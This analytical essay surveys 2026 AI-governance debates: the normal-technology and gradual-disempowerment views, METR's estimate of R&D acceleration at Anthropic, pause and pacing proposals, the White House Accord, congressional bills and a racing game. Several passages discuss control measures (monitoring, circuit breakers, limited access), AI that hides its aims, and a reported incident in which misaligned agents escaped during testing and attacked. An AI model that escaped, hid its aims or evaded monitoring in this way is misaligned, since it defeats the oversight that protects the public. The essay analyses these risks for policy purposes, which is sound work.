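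In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, arguing that it could not protect Britain while other countries kept building AI. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, comes from the government's answer, which continues "created in the US".

This is correct as a point about jurisdiction. A British switch could not turn off servers in Virginia, and a superintelligence in America could harm people in Britain. Likewise, an American power cut would not affect computers abroad.

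But the answer treats an emergency switch as a decision to stop developing AI. Britain could keep building AI and still want the means to shut down a dangerous system in a British data centre, even if it could not shut down systems abroad. The government's reason is a stronger argument against one country halting development, because rivals would gain from the delay. If the government is right that no country can protect itself alone, that is also a reason to seek an agreement with the United States, where many of the most capable systems are built.

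## Two 2025 papers on whether society can correct its course

An off switch is useful only if people can manage without the system it turns off. Two papers from 2025 reach opposite conclusions about whether societies that come to rely on AI will still be able to change course. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published that April, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that institutions will adapt to AI much as they adapted to electricity. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if no AI system rebels.

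Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only steady growth. They therefore disagree mainly about the failure-to-stop claim, but also about how much human work AI could eventually replace.

### Slow adoption as a brake

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from the slower work of turning it into products and getting people to use them. A hospital that wants to use a newly released model, for example, has to test it, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff.

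Electricity followed this pattern. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing does not reveal. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool based its predictions partly on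 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that comes too late to warn the doctor.

Real-world experience also takes time to gather. The game program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because companies could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved reliable. If most important uses of AI spread at that speed, regulators should have years to see what goes wrong.

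### Limiting what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also relies on distinguishing capability from power, as do Pinker's and Dean Ball's. They describe the feared loss of control in two steps: greater capability gives AI more power, and more power lets it escape control. They think people who fear superintelligence have given up too early on preventing the first step and so depend entirely on alignment. They would rather prevent that step by limiting what AI systems can reach. For example, a program that can propose a bank transfer but not make one has little power over the money, however capable it is.

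Many of the tools for this come from ordinary engineering. Operators can monitor a system, give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a large part of human work, just as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines.

They also doubt that AI will far surpass people assisted by AI. They predict that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here, because a persuasive enough AI could talk its operators into removing the limits.

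Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. They argue that its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. This argument, like a similar one of Pinker's, works for a machine that misunderstands its orders but not for one that hides its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that better detection can solve.

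The Hugging Face incident exposes a gap in the first half of their argument. They think AI's risks come mainly from its use rather than its development, but slow adoption does not protect against a system that escapes during testing. The second half holds up better, since stricter limits on the agents' access might have prevented the attack.

### Resilience or restriction

These views lead Narayanan and Kapoor to prefer resilience to nonproliferation. Resilience is the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, through measures such as licences to build models, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think nonproliferation would be very hard to enforce because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also concentrate AI in a few companies,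 and a flaw in one company's model could then affect everyone who relied on it.

They would put the main defences close to where harm occurs. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter can check the message for signs of fraud, whoever wrote it. Similarly, suppliers can screen orders for materials that could be used to make a biological weapon, whether or not the buyer had help from AI.

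Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals would help even if the two are wrong about superintelligence. These include early warning systems, duties to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Other proposals involve a conflict. Wide access to open-weight models would help defenders but, as they admit, could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They recommend such policies cautiously, with a readiness to change course. That readiness would help less with open-weight models than with most policies, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

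In 2026 they clarified how much protection they expect from slow adoption. The journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their view on jobs but not on safety. Their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explains that the two arguments are separate. Slow adoption protects jobs, but "an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Against attackers, they rely on defenders having equally good tools and on governments investing in resilience.

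They were unimpressed by what governments had invested so far. They describe the American federal government as hampered by veto points and excessive procedure, and warn that if it does not improve, it may have to fall back on restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective. This weakens the optimism of the original paper, because institutions that can adapt may still fail to do so, and by their account the American government mostly has not adapted yet.

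### How people could lose influence without a revolt

Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because of deliberate actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people to function. If AI removes that need, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if every right and procedure stays in place.

In the economy, the link is wages. For more than a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. People can easily buy coffee because they earn money and a long chain of growers, shippers and baristas wants some of it. If AI does most work more cheaply, money will no longer flow mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what people want. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people could move into more complex ones,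 but AI might take over those as well.

People could lose economic influence while growing richer. Suppose people's spending starts at 90% of the economy and grows by 2% a year, while spending by AI-run businesses for their own purposes starts at 10% and grows by 10% a year. After 40 years, people would spend more than twice as much as before, but their share would have fallen to about 31%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities, even as the economy booms.

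In the argument about culture, ideas and customs compete to spread. They have always needed people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, because communities that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to each other, that limit disappears. People may also get more and more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, which would give it great influence over what they believe.

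The paper's best example is minor. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile personality called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies easily imitated it, so the behaviour had spread partly through machines. But companies now usually adjust their models to prevent this, so the case also shows people correcting a problem.

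Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Their need for educated workers and willing soldiers historically encouraged them to fund schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers and are often less accountable to them. AI could generate tax revenue without workers and do the work of police and administrators without ever refusing an order. Elections might continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters, because it could function without their cooperation and suppress protests more easily.

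Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and a strong democracy. Its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of wealth. However, Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves when it doesn't.

### Why one system might not rescue another

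Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one can create new problems. For example, if people lost their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. They say this would solve the economic problem but make people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them. If the government controlled what AI systems could publish in order to protect culture, it would gain power over what voters know.

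An industry can also use its wealth to shape the government policy and public attitudes that might otherwise restrain it, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have similar reasons to oppose limits on it, and more money to spend doing so.

This shows only that such remedies can fail. A country that gave every citizen a secure share of AI profits while it still needed their work would be in a much stronger position than one that waited. But even ownership may not be enough. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost much of its power to entrepreneurs.

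### A series of reasonable decisions

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A sensible person might make any of the decisions in the following examples, which are based on the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

| Who decides | What they do | Why it makes sense | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Lets AI choose suppliers and investments | AI decides faster and better than the company's managers | Wages, and a say in what the economy produces |
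| A student | Avoids training for work that AI may soon do | The training might never pay for itself | The skills to take the work back later |
| A lonely person | Confides in an AI companion | It is patient and always available | Some of their influence on one another |
| A government | Replaces officials and police with AI | Services improve, and corruption and crime fall | Officials who can refuse an order |

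Each decision is easy to reverse at first, but becomes harder to reverse once the managers have left, fewer people have the skills, and rivals have made the same choice. This is a failure to give up AI, like the dependence on Claude 10, the future model that Ball imagined.

Society would fail to correct its course partly because people would not notice the problem. The usual signs of trouble would be missing: the economy would be growing, services would be improving, and each AI system might be doing exactly what its user asked. Aligning individual systems would therefore not be enough. The two-factor formula also becomes hard to apply, because dependence on AI is both the danger and the reason people cannot stop it.

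The process depends on AI eventually becoming better or cheaper than people at almost everything, but it does not require a sudden leap in capability. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether this will happen, and sees no reason why it should not. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that as machines take over some tasks, those tasks become cheap and people move to others, including controlling AI. If some of that work remains essential, people keep the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

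*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That is a large assumption, because the loss of influence might itself interrupt the progress. Voters who lost their jobs could demand a halt while their votes still counted, and people without wages would buy less from the companies that fund AI.

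Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" but give no probability. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. They describe a plausible path and explain why people might stay on it, but do not show how often societies in that position turn back, so their argument does not support any particular figure.

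They do think people can still intervene. They suggest limiting AI's role in critical decisions, taxing its profits, making democratic processes faster and developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They acknowledge that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

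### Does competition keep people in charge?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour human control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good for business. Driverless cars are their main example. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its driverless car unit. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect a company that insists on strict human oversight to lose to rivals that let AI decide.

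Both could be right at different times. Suppose human oversight costs a company $2 million a year and an accident would cost it $500 million. If oversight lowers the annual chance of an accident by one percentage point, it saves $5 million a year on average and is worth keeping. If a later model is so reliable that oversight lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, it saves $500,000, and the company does better without it. In both cases, the company ignores the public's loss of influence because it does not pay for that loss.

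The driverless car example is therefore good evidence about unreliable AI but little evidence about AI that works well, which is the main source of the danger described in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Regulation could change the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation, where companies cut corners on safety until governments made them bear the costs. But the injuries in those industries were visible and had a clear cause. The gradual loss of influence is more like the harm from social media. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the cause of that harm is hard to establish, that competition arguably made it worse and that regulators were slow.

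Competition between countries is a harder problem. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for countries to race to adopt AI unsafely, because the resulting accidents would mostly happen at home. But their analysis excludes military AI, and Kulveit and colleagues regard defence as one of the strongest pressures. Growth could have a similar effect. If one country kept people in charge and grew by 3% a year, while a rival handed control to AI and grew by 6%, the rival's economy would almost double relative to the first in 24 years. The first country might then feel unable to remain cautious, even if neither had accidents.

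### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene in time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears on part of that possibility. For the assessment, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

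The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. AP (2026) did not mention this limitation when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

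If a government needs four years to pass and enforce a law, AI developing at 1.4 times the old pace would make 5.6 years' worth of progress in that time. At twice the old pace it would make eight years' worth, and at 2.9 times nearly 12. A law based on AI as it was at the start of those four years would be out of date in all three cases, but much more so in the last.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. The extrapolation may be too simple, because work that people still do could slow the process as AI takes over the rest, although METR had not yet seen such a limit.

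Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated evidence of this kind, writing in 2025 that their argument would hold even if research on AI methods sped up without limit, because hospitals and factories would not change any faster. This is a strong reply on jobs and growth but a weaker one on safety, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

METR also found some evidence that companies themselves are late to recognise warning signs, which leaves them less time to respond. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

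Narayanan (2026) later stated the condition more openly in a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the normal technology view was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it", because no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. That is probably true, but sudden unemployment is not the main fear of either doomers or Kulveit and colleagues.

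### How quickly people are adopting AI

In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use raised labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Thompson found little sign of disruption by 2026 either. Economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, calls its adoption so normal that it is boring.

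Spending on AI looks less ordinary. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at a rate that would multiply it by eight in a year. Revenue is only a rough measure of adoption, because heavy buying by a few software companies can raise it without much change elsewhere. Still, if organisations were the main obstacle to adoption, one would not expect growth to speed up for three years.

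Economic statistics that show little disruption are compatible with both papers. If AI did 2% of a country's work and that share doubled every year, it would reach 8% after two years, which national figures might barely show, and 64% after five. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology.

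Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that adoption rarely keeps doubling, because the easiest uses come first. They also object to reading "normal" as "minor". *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that they mean neither mundane nor predictable, and Narayanan has compared AI's likely effects to those of the Industrial Revolution. That comparison is less comforting than the word "normal", since industrialisation, as their original paper says, brought rapid urban growth, harsh working conditions and exploitation, which helped give rise to socialism.

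### Doubting the pace but not the direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) offers a way to weigh this evidence. He describes three predictions popular among people who work on AI safety: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will rapidly transform the world. Each prediction combines a view about AI's direction with a view about its speed and scale. Williams is sympathetic to sceptics such as Pinker and Narayanan, but thinks their best arguments count only against the predicted speed and scale.

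Past forecasts give some support to this. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Williams also cites the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024, so annual growth has risen from roughly threefold to between eightfold and sixteenfold. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

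Doubts about pace matter a lot for the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, but less for *Gradual Disempowerment*. Dependence that builds over 50 years could be as hard to undo as dependence that builds over 10, and each generation would be used to a little more of it. Slower change gives institutions more time to act, but whether they use that time depends on their incentives.

For that reason, the disagreement about competition is more important than the one about speed, and researchers can study it now. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions, and its role in law and policing. Narayanan and Kapoor want to monitor how quickly people adopt AI in consequential work. If companies kept human oversight after their AI systems became reliable enough to do without it, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor. If companies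 dropped oversight as soon as it stopped paying for itself, Kulveit and colleagues would have the better case, however long the process took.

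## Attempts to slow or halt frontier AI

Competition can push companies to drop human oversight once it is no longer worth the expense. It also makes slowing down hard, because the company that slows bears the loss while everyone shares the extra safety. Attempts to overcome this problem include an open letter, a plan from a chief executive, a voluntary accord and several bills in the US Congress. All concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the companies that build them. So far, none has legally obliged any company to slow down.

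### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a pause. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

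Anthropic's chief executive still thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers would have learned little from the extra time because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone much or to act coherently in the world. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. His point is reasonable for alignment research, but governments could also have used the time to work out how to check that companies were keeping to a pause.

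In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

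By September Amodei wanted an actual slowdown, for two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown how far a determined group of agents would go. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

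Amodei's plan has three parts. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could check its promises and report incidents, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Under this "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

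Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators and has since begun working with some. Evaluators' reports do not themselves slow development, so any slowdown would have to come from the agreements. Some of those are legally difficult even within the United States, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to limit. Amodei acknowledges that they would need government support.

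Two of his rivals, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, endorsed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown on 12 September, the day it appeared, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). President Trump was less receptive and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The endorsements are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because a company gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it intends to slow down itself. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

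### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

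The accord sets no limit on how capable AI may become or how quickly. It mainly addresses failures to notice warning signs. A team required to follow up alerts and report to a board committee might have connected the signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack.

No one can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House has since given companies until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. Missing the deadline would break no law, but a company might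 be reluctant to anger an administration that forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June.

### The bills in Congress

In mid-September, senators had three AI bills to consider: Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, John Kennedy's kill switch bill, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). The House already had Ted Lieu's bill on emergency shutdown orders, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

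By December there were three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors had presented the original version as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

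| Measure | What it would stop | Who could enforce it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Nobody, unless governments stepped in | No major laboratory paused |
| Amodei's plan | Progress too fast for safety work to keep up | Companies and governments, if they agree | Evaluators at work in Anthropic, but no agreed speed limit |
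| White House Accord | Nothing directly | Nobody, in law | Auditors due by 31 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department, using independent evaluators | Revised bill, no formal Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | Commerce Department, using independent evaluators | Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
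| SAFE AI Act | Use or release of models that fail government standards, and progress above a set speed | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

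It is also the only one of the three that deals directly with speed. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or what goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic, companies will make three years' worth of progress in that time.

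Supporters of these bills argue that promises are not enough. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wants a law requiring every company to admit independent monitors. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors said, "No industry gets to police itself," in the release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

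None of the bills is close to becoming law. Any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then have more control over what comes to a vote, but Trump could veto any bill that passes.

Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its chief executive's essays. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Either the company changed its position in that month, or it was asking for different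 things in public and in private.

### A game between two developers

A simple game between two developers shows why companies might race even if they would all prefer to slow down, and what could change their minds. Each developer chooses whether to race or hold back, and points measure how well each does.

| Choices | If racing is safe | With a 50% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
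| One races, the other holds back | Racer 5, other 0 | Racer −2.5, other −5 |
| Both race | 1 each | −4.5 each |

If racing is safe, each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

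Now suppose that whenever anyone races, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both developers 10 points and replaces their usual payoff. The lone racer's average payoff becomes

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−10) = −2.5

Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, because 3 is better than −2.5. But racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, because −4.5 is slightly better than −5. The developers now need to trust each other rather than overcome a temptation to cheat, so game theorists call this version an assurance game.

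The change begins well below 50%. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, a developer whose rival holds back should do the same when

5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* < 3, or *p* > 2/15, about 13%

For any *p* below 1, a developer does worse by holding back alone. Its rival's racing already creates the danger, and a developer that also races gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0 if nothing goes wrong.

How much the developers need to trust each other depends on how dangerous they think racing is. If they put the risk at 50%, a developer does better to hold back when it sees more than about an 8% chance that its rival will too. At a 20% risk, that chance must be more than 44%. At a risk just above 13%, the developer must be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

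Since *p* is the chance of an actual catastrophe, it already allows for people stopping the danger in time. Anna's estimate was 0.9% and Ben's was 10%, so with these payoffs both would race. One unworried developer can also start a race. If it puts the risk at 5%, it expects 4.25 from racing alone, which is more than 3, so it will race. A rival that puts the risk at 50% can predict this, and its best reply is to race too. Coxon thought the Hugging Face incident had made an agreement more feasible, and an incident could have that effect if it alarmed every developer at once.

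An enforced law changes the payoffs without anyone having to change their mind about the risk. A fine worth 2.5 points would reduce the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2.5, even if racing were perfectly safe, and would reduce the payoff when both race from 1 to −1.5. Each developer would then hold back whatever its rival did. If the authorities caught only half of those who raced, the fine would have to be twice as large to have the same effect. Evaluators inside companies would help by making violations easier to detect.

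The model leaves out a lot. There are more than two developers, and if each of ten were independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35%. Real developers can also slow down partly, watch what their rivals do and respond, which makes cooperation easier. The point values are also arbitrary. If a catastrophe cost 100 points instead of 10, a developer with a cautious rival should hold back at any risk above about 2%. Most of the people a catastrophe would kill do not work for AI companies, so a developer that counted only its own losses would race too readily.

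The most important thing the model leaves out is probably that the risk could depend on who races. Marks said AI companies expect a less responsible rival to win if they don't race. A developer that expects this may regard its own racing as a safety measure, and so race at levels of risk where, in the model, it would hold back.

### Why call for a halt if AI cannot be stopped?

Critics sometimes accuse doomers of contradicting themselves by claiming that nobody can stop AI while calling on governments to halt it.

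Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would be impossible to stop, but this does not contradict their call to stop people from building one. To prevent its construction, governments would have to control companies, which need chips, electricity and money, and which usually obey the law. Governments would have to act before a superintelligence exists, just as a pilot who aborts a takeoff must brake before the plane is going too fast to stop on the runway.

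A better version of the charge is that doomers expect governments and companies to miss warnings, act slowly and give in to competition, yet a worldwide halt would require those same institutions to cooperate, possibly for decades. If an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 46% chance of collapsing within 20 years.

Proponents can reply that halting frontier AI is still easier than stopping a rogue superintelligence. Governments would have months or years to arrange a halt, using familiar tools such as inspections and export controls, and no machine would be working against them. Officials facing a rogue superintelligence might have hours, and under current law they could not even cut its electricity quickly. But a halt could be easier and still be unlikely. Anyone who is nearly certain that people will fail to hold back should also expect the campaign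 for a halt to fail.

A campaign to slow or halt frontier AI could be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. If it has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise be 50% likely, it lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is a lot for a political campaign to achieve.

### Rivals abroad

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are so large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if it ever stopped believing that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

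The argument about rivals is strongest against a country that halts alone, but it also applies to Amodei's milder slowdown. If American companies were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could slow down by nine months in total before losing their lead. His extra year or two would then require China to slow down too, either by agreement or because export controls kept it short of chips.

An agreement looks difficult to reach. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, but a Brookings briefing written that month is titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. More encouragingly, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would help each side learn about dangers that both have reason to avoid, though it would not slow AI development.

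If the country that builds superintelligence can control it, losing the race to an authoritarian rival could be disastrous. But if nobody can control it, as the failure-to-stop claim holds, it hardly matters who builds it, and China's leaders have as much reason to avoid it as America's. Amodei's position is consistent because he thinks careful companies can keep control. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, so they expect every country to lose, whichever builds it first.

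### Surveillance and concentrated power

To enforce a halt, governments would have to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what they are doing with them. At first this might mean inspecting only the biggest data centres. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed halved every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch many more sites. A long halt might eventually mean restricting what researchers could study or publish.

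Whoever ran such a system would have great power. Officials could exempt their own military or favour companies that supported the government, and an international body would be hard for voters to remove.

These are serious drawbacks, and they grow with the length of the halt. But a race also concentrates power. If one company or country gets far ahead in a technology that can do most human work, it will not need surveillance powers to dominate the others. Inspections of large data centres, with a fixed end date and courts to hear appeals, would probably threaten liberty much less than a permanent system that tried to cover every computer.

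### The cost of delay

Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even a short delay in AI development could be fatal for people who are ill now.

A rough calculation shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a one-year delay would cost 6 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, extinction would cost 8 billion lives, even if future generations count for nothing. A year's delay would therefore save more lives than it cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than

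6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

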